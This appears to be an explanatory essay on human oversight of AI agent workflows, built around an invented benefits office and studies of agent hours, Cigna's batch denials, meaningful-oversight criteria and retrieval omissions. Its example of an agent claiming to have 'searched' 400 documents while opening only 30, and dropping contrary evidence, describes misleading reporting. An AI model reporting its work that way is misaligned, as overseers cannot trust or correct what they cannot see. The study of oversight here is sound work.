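# Human oversight of AI workflows when people cannot review every interaction

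## Human oversight and the volume of AI work

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what AI systems do and correct the systems or their results when something goes wrong. Early chatbots needed no special arrangements for this, because a person typed a question and read the answer before deciding what to do with it. Much AI work no longer happens that way. AI systems now search through files, pass what they find to other AI systems, write reports and carry out decisions. One request can set off hundreds of steps that nobody watches, but the official or manager responsible for the outcome is still responsible for all of it.

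The example here is an invented office that decides about 500 housing benefit claims a day and has handed most of the routine work to AI. When a claim arrives, one AI system searches the claimant's file and the benefit rules. A second uses the results to draft a finding, for instance that the claimant's income is over the limit. A third acts on the finding by sending the claimant a letter and stopping the payment.

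The whole chain is an *AI workflow*, a series of steps, some or all done by AI, that ends in a document, a decision or an action. Each of the three systems is an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software. In a *tool call*, the language model inside the agent writes a request in a fixed format, another program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. The first agent mostly does *retrieval*, in which a search picks documents or passages out of a store and gives them to the model to write from, so a payslip that the search misses plays no part in the finding.

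An *interaction* is a single exchange or step, such as a query, an answer or a tool call. The *trace* is the stored record of the steps, sources and tool calls. The *overseer* is the person whose job is to watch the workflow and correct it, in this office a senior caseworker. Her *visibility* is how much she can find out about what the agents read, left out, concluded and did.

The reviewer can oversee the workflow in two ways. With a *human in the loop*, the workflow stops until a person acts, so no letter goes out before she approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the workflow runs by itself while she watches and can step in. When she goes to lunch, claims pile up under the first arrangement, but letters keep going out under the second.

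### What checking every step assumes

The most natural form of oversight is *interaction-by-interaction review*, in which a person checks each interaction before or after it takes effect. This may well be the best approach for a small volume of work, but it relies on assumptions that were nearly always true of chatbots and often aren't true of agents.

To check an interaction, the caseworker must know that the workflow exists, and someone must have recorded the interaction where she can open it. If the search runs inside a supplier's product that stores only the final answer, she cannot check the search. She also has to understand the record. She may be able to see that a tool call returned forty rows of payment codes without knowing what the codes mean. Even with a clear sentence like "income exceeds the limit", she would have to open the payslips to check that it is true. Finally, she has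 to be able to change the result before the payment stops and the rent goes unpaid, because after that she can only repair the damage.

Meaningful oversight takes more than this, but without this much there is no review of any kind.

### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

Suppose all of it holds. Each of the 500 claims takes about 20 interactions, which makes 10,000 a day, and the office allows a reviewer 30 seconds for each. That comes to 300,000 seconds, or a little over 83 hours. At eight hours a day, with no breaks and no meetings, the office needs 10.4 full-time reviewers. In general:

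reviewers needed = (interactions per day × time for each) ÷ hours one reviewer works per day

An office that once employed sixty caseworkers might consider ten reviewers a good saving, but the number it needs grows with both the time each review takes and the number of interactions. Thirty seconds is enough to glance at a tool call, but not to open three payslips and check a sum. If each review takes five minutes, the same day's work takes 833 hours and 104 reviewers, which is more people than the office had before it bought any agents. If reviews stay at thirty seconds but the office adds a fourth agent that checks addresses, at five interactions a claim, the daily total rises to 12,500 interactions and the office needs thirteen reviewers instead of ten and a half.

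The ten-thousandth interaction takes as long to check as the first, and the reviewer is probably worse at checking by then, because reviewing in bulk leads to approval fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion). The office can also double its agents far faster than it can find and train ten more reviewers.

Suppose the office employs one reviewer, who works for eight hours. If she must cover all 10,000 interactions, she has 2.9 seconds for each. If she takes her full 30 seconds on each, she reviews 960 and never sees the other 9,040. An office that promises human review of every interaction but employs only one reviewer has chosen one of these outcomes, perhaps without realizing it.

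### A company that measured its own agents

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has measured the same problem among its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean digest of the study, gives the ratio for the research organisation alone as nineteen to one. The study drew on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, a staff survey, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

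The six-to-one figure depends on how Wilmers and colleagues counted hours. For agents, they counted only sessions that an employee had started and directed, included the hours of sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for itself), and dropped any wait of more than thirty minutes. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. Six to one therefore means about 240 agent hours per employee per week, or more than one agent running day and night for every employee. The true ratio could be lower, since people at a fast-growing AI company may well work more than 40 hours a week, and the agents' total seems to include shorter waits. It could also be higher, because the count excludes agents that run with no employee directing them.

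The researchers also estimated review time, based on how long an employee would need just to read what their own agents wrote. They counted each token (a word fragment, the unit in which a model writes) as three-quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a commentary by a writer on software and complex systems, gives the results by department. The word counts in the last column follow from the assumed reading speed.

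| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading around the clock would still get through less than half of the text. Reading all of it would take between ten and eleven full-time readers per engineer. People read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, but they find mistakes in program code more slowly. The estimate also leaves out everything the agents read, which an overseer would need to judge whether a conclusion followed from the evidence.

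People don't need to read everything an AI agent writes, since much of it is intermediate work. Managers never read every draft their staff threw away either, but the staff had read their own drafts. When a caseworker wrote the letter that stopped a payment, at least one person knew what was in the file. If an agent writes that letter, nobody may know, and in that case the manager no longer has the same reason to trust work she hasn't seen.

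The shortage also leaves agents idle. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The question is fair because an idle agent does little harm. Having agents stop less often would reduce the waiting, but more of their work would take effect before anyone read it, and that may do a lot of harm.

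The agents' requests also aren't sorted by urgency. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding. The overseer therefore has to use some of her attention to work out which requests need it.

### Meta-work

Employees responded by doing what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which means building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the pipelines they run in. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein reports that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. Some employees wrote specifications for runs with many agents, or gave agents performance reviews. Others built an agent to sort other agents' requests, or had one agent review another's output. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in an April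 2026 staff survey, a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a move from doing the work to managing Claudes.

None of this would surprise the cognitive systems engineers who began studying automation in safety-critical systems in the early 1980s. Hochstein takes their field's central lesson to be that new automation changes the kind of work people do, rather than simply reducing the amount. The benefits office should therefore expect its caseworkers to decide fewer claims and some of them to spend the day keeping track of agents.

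The 22% figure is less precise than it looks, though, because an automatic classifier produced it from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It is also a share of sessions, so it doesn't show how much of the working day went to meta-work. Meta-work is also broader than oversight. Park's categories include writing reusable instructions for Claude and documenting how a team works, both of which an employee can do without catching any errors.

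The study found some evidence that code did not get worse as people read less of it. The researchers compared code written by agents with code written by hand, where the same person had submitted both in the same month to the same part of the codebase. They measured how much of it people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed to fix a bug, and how often they reversed the change outright. Deletions and reversals were no more common for the agents' code. The comparison is careful and deserves some weight, but people delete or reverse faulty code only after they notice the fault, so these measures miss any flaw that nobody noticed. A benefits office would also find the test hard to copy, because it can't check a decision the way engineers can run a program to see whether it works, and a wrongly refused claimant may never appeal.

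### Beyond one AI company

Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't redo the analysis. The company tripled in size in a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of agents from other changes, and the researchers caution that employees did not take up the tools at random. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it makes and sells the agents, and one employee described a constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a "leading indicator" for the rest of the economy. That may be true, but a housing office has no particular reason to reach nineteen agent hours for each human hour.

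People outside the company also use AI heavily. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In a survey of businesses for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% used agents for multi-stage workflows, though only 16% used them across departments or for end-to-end processes.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies, offers a better contrast. All the companies use Claude, so they are not average employers, but they include long-established manufacturers and law firms. They described reduced hiring and few layoffs. Interviews can't yield a ratio of agent hours to human hours, but these show that to ordinary employees the shortage of attention looks like a quarrel between colleagues.

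Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes the "Claude grenade", in which a heavy user sends the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or has Claude write an email to the whole company. The sender may have spent seconds on it, but each recipient needs ten minutes or more to work out what the sender wants. Recipients, who never agreed to the extra work, now do the checking instead of the sender. One colleague announced in a group chat that the AI emails would go unread. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Such a forecast can read as smoothly as a sound one, so catching the problem presumably took someone who knew which assumptions were current.

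People may not understand an AI's work well enough to review it, even when there is little of it. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, used Claude to build a program that monitors filtration rates. The inspector learned only from Claude that the programming language was called Python, and couldn't review the code despite having access to all of it.

The other companies differ most from Anthropic in which work an overseer can see. Inside Anthropic, work in unlogged meetings and private messages is, in the study's words, "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", so records are plentiful and the difficulty is getting through them. In the other companies, some employees keep their automated workflows to themselves. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.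 Their silence makes sense, since only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit directly helped the employees. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this problem, because hidden workflows are never among the interactions they could review.

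## What makes oversight meaningful

A person at every desk, a signature on every letter and someone to blame for every mistake don't show that anyone is overseeing the AI agents. Suppose the benefits office hired its ten reviewers after all, and each of them approved nearly a thousand interactions a day. A reviewer could sit in front of a screen without understanding it, sign a letter without reading the file, and take the blame for a decision she had no way to stop.

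Oversight is *meaningful* when the overseer knows enough about the workflow to notice when something is going wrong, and is able and willing to act. Some researchers call this "effective" oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that nearly all of the work currently falls on users, who have few tools for it.

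### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set out four conditions that a person must meet to be an effective overseer.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power a person needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to ignore a program's ranking of applicants and report the problem to its supplier. A caseworker whose "object" button does nothing has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If she can halt all 500 claims but would then face an unpleasant meeting with the director, the option is real, though she may rarely use it.

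*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what might go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. She doesn't need perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer may understand more when she has to review only a preselected part of the output.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. A caseworker may lack it if she hasn't slept, or if her job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

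The last condition is *fitting intentions*. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A caseworker who must catch wrong refusals and clear the backlog by Friday has conflicting goals, even if she is honest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying jobs could encourage good intentions, but says designers may not be able to stop an overseer who has bad ones.

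According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, printing a caseworker's name on the office's letter isn't enough to make her responsible.

The definition doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues left this vague on purpose, since a factory and an admissions office need different things. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrived at a similar list after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, but they name timely intervention as a separate component. This seems a useful addition for agents, which can finish acting before anyone opens the trace.

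### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a hard case, although its software is much simpler than an AI agent. Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that justify it. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, for a signature on the denial.

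In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. The records also show that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received only 9.5 seconds.

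Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a published account, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It says the process runs after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the mismatches.

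Most of this doesn't answer the complaint, even if it is true. Few people mind if software approves their claim in a fraction of a second, and the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the other 6%. Cigna sent ProPublica four specific objections after publication but didn't dispute the 1.2 seconds in any of them. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, however, Cigna (2025) denied the whole paragraph that contained the figure.

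If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors presumably had causal power, since they could have declined to sign. But they lacked epistemic access, because medical directors saw no patient records, according to former employees. Their intentions may also have been under some pressure, since Cigna sent each of them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The best defence of the process is that people exercised their judgement when they wrote the list. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Making such judgements in advance could be a reasonable way to oversee many small decisions, but only if someone checks how the list works on actual patients. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay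 for it, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

One mistaken denial isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But in the same 100 hours, Cigna's doctors could have read 1,200 files properly, at five minutes each. Although that is only 0.4% of the denials, they would have learned far more about whether the list was any good.

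The lawsuit is partly about whether a medical director's signature counts as a decision. According to the patients, their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. A federal judge rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' main allegations as true, so the order is not a finding about what the doctors did. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides were still gathering evidence and the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

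### Seeing everything or stopping everything

Cigna's doctors had power but lacked knowledge. We can compare the importance of the two by imagining two reviewers in the benefits office. Anna sees every step of all 500 claims a day but can't stop anything. Ben opens five random claims a day but can reverse any decision and shut down the whole workflow.

Suppose the search agent begins to misread the payslips of people on weekly pay, so that 4% of the findings are wrong and 20 wrong letters go out each day. Anna sees every one, and after 250 working days she has watched 5,000 go out. Ben has to open 25 claims, on average, to find a wrong one, which takes him five days. By then about 100 wrong letters have gone out, but he can halt the agents, get the search repaired and reopen the earlier claims.

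Ben does so much better because a single fault caused all the errors. If the 20 errors a day were unrelated slips, he would catch about one in a hundred and learn little from each. He would need about eight years, on average, to come across a fault that affected one claimant a month. He also has to recognise a wrong finding when he sees one, and five days would be too late to help a family that loses its home within two days.

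Anna is what Sterz and colleagues call a mere observer, so her oversight isn't effective however much she sees. The office could fix this quite easily by giving her the phone number of someone who can stop the payments and will listen to her.

### Tracking and tracing

Anna and Ben are both individual overseers. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look instead at the whole arrangement of people and machines. Starting from the debate over autonomous weapons, they propose two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

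The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. A record of right answers isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did it by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

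A benefits agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one-off back pay doesn't count toward the income limit. The agent might correctly refuse a hundred people whose latest payslip is over the limit, then wrongly refuse someone whose payslip is over it only because of back pay. The office can test for this error by giving the agent two invented claims that differ only in the back pay and checking whether the decision changes. This doesn't require anyone to read real claims, but it only covers differences that somebody thought of.

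Under the *tracing* condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who can properly bear responsibility for it. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, if a director buys the agents without asking whether caseworkers can stop a payment, responsibility for a wrongly stopped payment may trace back to the purchase.

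The two accounts differ over bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues would call a racist overseer ineffective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, because their conditions concern who is in control, and those people may have bad goals. They also allow the reasons a system must track to come from designers or legislators as well as the operator, so a workflow could meet the tracking condition while the caseworker is absent.

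### Blame without control

When nobody checks who was responsible for a failure, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. An article on AIhub explains that such a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Anna is an obvious candidate. If a claimant sues, the logs will show that she had the wrong finding on her screen and did nothing, but they may not show that there was nothing she could do.

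The AIhub article adds that Elish's idea leaves out what such people do on ordinary days. They quietly correct the system's mistakes, and the system gets credit for being reliable. This may make their position worse, since a manager who believes the agents rarely fail is more likely to suspect the caseworker when something goes wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people notice when they have no real control. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. But an overseer's own sense of responsibility does not affect whom her employer will blame. Before blaming a caseworker, the office should ask whether she could have prevented the outcome and whether she had a fair chance of knowing that she should.

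### What the person is there to do

Preventing harm is only one reason organisations put people into AI workflows. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers should stop carelessly adding a person and should regulate the combined system of human and machine. Putting people and software together doesn't automatically combine their different strengths, and it creates problems that neither has alone.

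It helps to know what role the person is meant to play. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine possible roles, which can overlap. Five matter most in the benefits office, and they differ greatly in how much a caseworker has to see.

| Role | What the caseworker does | Must she look at every claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds and fixes wrong or biased findings | Not if the same faults keep recurring |
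| Resilience | Takes over or shuts down the agents in an emergency | No, but she needs a warning and a working switch |
| Justificatory | Gives claimants reasons for a decision | Only where someone needs the reasons |
| Dignitary | Makes sure that a human being considers the claimant's situation | Yes, wherever the office owes claimants this |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | No, but she needs real power and knowledge |

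If an office hires one caseworker for all five roles, she may not be able to do them all at once. If she spends the day listening to claimants, she isn't watching for faults in the search agent.

### Whether someone must review every interaction

The case against reviewing everything needs only a few steps:

1. The purpose of overseeing an AI workflow is to reduce the risk that it harms people.
2. An overseer can serve that purpose if she has enough causal power, epistemic access and self-control, along with fitting intentions.
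3. She can have enough of all four without looking at every interaction.
4. So meaningful oversight does not require anyone to review every interaction.

The second premise is close to Sterz and colleagues' definition, and it seems right as long as nobody expects oversight to catch every error. The third premise, which rests mainly on Ben's case, holds when faults repeat and the office can undo the damage, but it looks doubtful when faults are rare or the damage is irreversible. A workflow that can do serious and permanent harm in one step may well need a person at that step, but that doesn't mean it needs one at all 10,000 interactions.

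Reviewing everything can also make oversight worse. The office's single reviewer would have 2.9 seconds for each interaction, little more than twice the time that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim. She would see every interaction but lose most of her epistemic access.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Oversight may have purposes other than reducing harm, and a person facing a serious decision may be owed individual consideration even if the machine would get it right. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what is at stake, including the hardship people face when their benefits stop. Van Terheyden's complaint was partly about this. He objected that the decision came from "someone with no knowledge of me", which would have been true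 even if Cigna had been right about the test.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that O'Connell and Asaro take a similar view of autonomous weapons, holding that a human operator must decide whether to begin each attack. Better software wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. Losing housing benefit is much less serious than being killed, but serious enough for the same kind of worry to apply.

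This objection is a good one, but it supports involving a person in each decision, not in each interaction. A claimant may reasonably want a person to consider her circumstances before her payment stops, but she has no obvious interest in whether anyone inspected a particular tool call. She also probably doesn't need a hearing if the office is about to approve her claim.

That makes the demand much easier to meet. Suppose 60 of the day's 500 claims end in a refusal or a stopped payment. If a caseworker spends 20 minutes on each, the office needs 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half caseworkers. That is about a quarter of the number it would need to glance at every interaction.

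The office could save more by offering individual consideration only on request, but it would miss many people who need it and won't ask. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. At that rate, three of the 60 claimants would reach a human. The caseworker also needs the authority to change the result. The Jotwell essay cites the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that the person who hears a case must also decide it. If a caseworker listens sympathetically for 20 minutes but still has to send the agents' letter, the claimant has not received the consideration that the objection requires.

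## How retrieval and combination hide the evidence

A caseworker may have 20 minutes for a claim and full authority to change the result, but she still depends on the agents for what she reads. If they have left something out, she may judge the rest well and still get the case wrong. Her director has the same problem with reports on the whole service.

Suppose the director asks an agent whether the office's new online claim form is working. The agent searches 400 documents, including staff reports, complaints, surveys and letters from charities. It concludes that the form works well and cites 12 of the documents. The director reads all 12, which takes an hour at five minutes each. Every one is genuine and supports the sentence that cites it. But she has seen only 3% of the documents. Five of the other 388 report that claimants gave up halfway through the form, and she can't learn that from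 the agent's answer or the documents it cites.

A false or unsupported statement is an *error of commission*, and leaving out something that should have been included is an *error of omission*. A citation check compares each statement with its source, so it can find a made-up survey or a misquoted figure, but it can't find an omission because there is no statement to check.

Missing five of the 400 documents can matter because most of the 400 probably have little to do with the question. If only the 12 and the five bear on it, the director has missed 29% of the relevant evidence. She could open more documents at random, but 12 more would give her only about a 15% chance of finding at least one of the five. She would need to open 50 for an even chance and 143 for a 90% chance. Reading all 388 would take 32 hours, and she was using the agent to avoid that work.

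### What a citation check can find

Citation checks are still worth doing because AI systems make many errors of commission. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they kept opinion apart from fact. The study tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

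Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* gives results for 2,709 of the answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. The sourcing average is a little misleading because, according to the BBC/EBU report, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, while every other assistant was below 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

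These were free consumer products more than a year ago, so the 45% is not a reliable estimate for an agent that an office buys today. The kinds of failure are more likely to last than the rate. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists invented links, false claims about whether a source is available, and sources that a reader can't easily reach to check. The journalists knew the news, so they could also mark an answer down for missing context, but the director can't do that because she asked the agent about something she didn't know.

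A citation check also requires someone to open the citations. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports a Pew Research Center analysis of Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing data. Of 68,879 searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that produced one.

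The summaries didn't necessarily mislead the other 99%. Many people presumably wanted a fact that didn't matter much, and the searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. An official deciding about someone's rent ought to click more often. But Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. If the director is like those users, the 12 citations will reassure her before she opens any of them.

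### Searching, reaching and ranking

The five missing documents could have dropped out at several points.

| Document | Where it dropped out | What the director would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters from a hostel about "the website" | The agent searched for "online form" | The search terms |
| A handwritten complaint, stored as a scan | The search couldn't read the image | A list of unreadable files |
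| A charity's survey | It ranked 31st, and the agent opened the first 30 | The full ranking |
| A caseworker's report | The agent opened it but left it out of the answer | The report itself |

The agent can truthfully say that it searched 400 documents even though it opened only 30. The director will probably take "searched" to mean much the same as "read".

The wording of a search matters because the agent has to choose it before reading the documents. Some searches match words, so a search for "online form" misses a letter that only mentions "the website". Others convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then return the passages closest to the question. These cope better with synonyms but can still favour one side, since a search for "benefits of the online form" will tend to return passages about its benefits.

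A simpler problem is that an agent can't search a file it has no permission to open, or a phone call that nobody wrote down. In a benefits office, the people who struggle most with an online form may be the ones who phone, so the missing evidence is unlikely to be a random sample.

Next, the search ranks its results, and the agent keeps only the top ones, because reading costs money and a model can take in only so much text at once. The ranking usually reflects how closely a passage resembles the question, not how much it matters. A supplier's leaflet headed "How well does the online form work?" may outrank a letter about a man who lost his room. Many systems also rank passages instead of whole documents, so the agent may receive a paragraph that states a rule without the next paragraph, which contains the exception.

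Omissions are hard to measure because somebody has to know the complete answer in advance. In a 2026 post for Anthropic, Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking virus outbreaks, describes how her team wrote 120 realistic requests for genetic sequences from a public virus database and verified by hand how many records each should return. They then gave the requests to several research agents. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% for the worst system to 91.3% for the best, and newer models did much better than older ones.

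One request was for Ebola sequences from people in Africa in the first half of 2014, with several further conditions. The right answer was 266 records. Given the same prompt three times, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, returned 106 records, then 15, then 5.

The researchers used each set to estimate when the viruses in the outbreak last had a common ancestor. The full set gave January 2014. The two smaller sets were visibly incomplete, and one gave 1922, which would make a virologist suspicious. The set of 106 is more worrying because its date, April 2014, was wrong but believable. It had no sequences from Guinea. Someone could open all 106 records, find nothing false, and still date the outbreak three months too late. A person who knew that the epidemic began in Guinea might notice the gap, but only by thinking about what the set should contain.

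The agents mostly failed by stopping partway through long lists of results or applying a filter incorrectly, and they did worse once a request had more than three or four conditions. Luebbert's team then gave them gget virus, an ordinary program that runs the search by fixed rules and logs how it got the result. Accuracy rose above 90% for every agent and reached 99.7% for the best. An office worried about omissions may therefore benefit more from a better search tool than from a better model.

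Luebbert thinks that models may soon do nearly as well without such help, but she would still avoid having an agent work out the search from scratch every time, since the result may be slower, more expensive and harder to audit. This lesson only partly applies to the director's question, because a request for virus records has a definite right answer, while no one can list in advance every document that bears on whether a form works.

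### Compressing what people wrote

The search found the caseworker's report, but the agent left it out of its answer. The UK government's Consult tool is a good example of this stage because officials checked its output against the original text.

The government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, generates a long list of themes from the responses and then condenses it. Officials revise and approve the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, so a paragraph about someone's life is recorded only as ticks in a table. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Incubator's page about the tool, initial testing suggested it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods.

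In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions covered a much larger consultation on health and disability benefits. In both evaluations, reviewers saw each response beside the themes Consult had chosen, and could add or remove themes.

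| | Cosmetic procedures | Health and disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People checking the themes | 6 | 125 |
| Responses left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1 score | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Median time for each check | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Themes added by reviewers | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes removed by reviewers | 763 | 6,498 |

The F1 score combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, so it falls with errors of commission. *Recall* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found, so it falls with omissions. The formula is:

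F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult chooses theme A and the reviewer chooses A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. In both evaluations the reviewers added far more themes than they removed, so most of the disagreements were over themes Consult had left out. The Incubator suggests that reviewers leaned towards including more themes than Consult did.

Even at 19 seconds, the checks in the benefits consultation were very different from Cigna's. The responses that took reviewers 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which a person can read in about eight seconds. The reviewers also had the whole response in front of them, so they could see what Consult had missed. The director can't see what was missed from her 12 citations.

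The Incubator's strongest claim is that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other, and it concludes that the tool's mapping is at least as good as a human process. That may well be true, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures come from different phases. Two people chose identical themes for 65% of responses, with an F1 score of 0.710, but that figure comes from a first phase of 17,000 responses. Consult's figure comes from a second phase of 70,738, after experts had given more feedback on the themes. Reviewers also saw Consult's choices before making their own, and any choice they left unchanged counted as agreement. In a separate set of responses from a campaign website, Consult's score against reviewers rose from below 0.5 in the first phase to about 0.86 in the second, so the phase can apparently make a large difference.

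The Scottish evaluation shows more clearly how a point can get lost. Reviewers could mark a response "Other" if it raised something outside the list of themes. They did so 793 times, and Consult did so 47 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes, and some were a way to record a negative response. But the reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, which means they were dropped when the list was shortened.

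Makinson and colleagues found that the corrections made little difference to the overall ranking of themes, which they regard as the main thing policymakers use. This is mostly right, although on one question Consult ranked theme A first, by 318 responses to 277, while the reviewers ranked theme B first, by 329 to 250. They treat that as a small change because neither theme moved more than one place, but it might matter to a minister who asked which theme people had raised most often.

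Rankings also give officials little information about rare points. In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 in the second phase. The Incubator reasonably takes this as a sign that the list missed no common theme. But in a consultation, one response pointing out that a new rule would stop payments to people in hospital may matter more than 300 calling the rule unfair. To find that response, officials would need to open the original responses, which they can still do from Consult's dashboard.

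### Merging sources and handing them over

Sources often conflict, and an agent that has to give one answer must resolve the conflict. Suppose the income limit for housing benefit is £1,800 a month. A claimant's latest payslip shows £1,900, but her bank statements show £1,650 in every earlier month. The search agent notes that the latest figure is higher than usual and may include back pay, which doesn't count towards the limit. The drafting agent has to give a single number, so it writes "income: £1,900" and cites the payslip. A third agent compares £1,900 with £1,800 and stops the payment.

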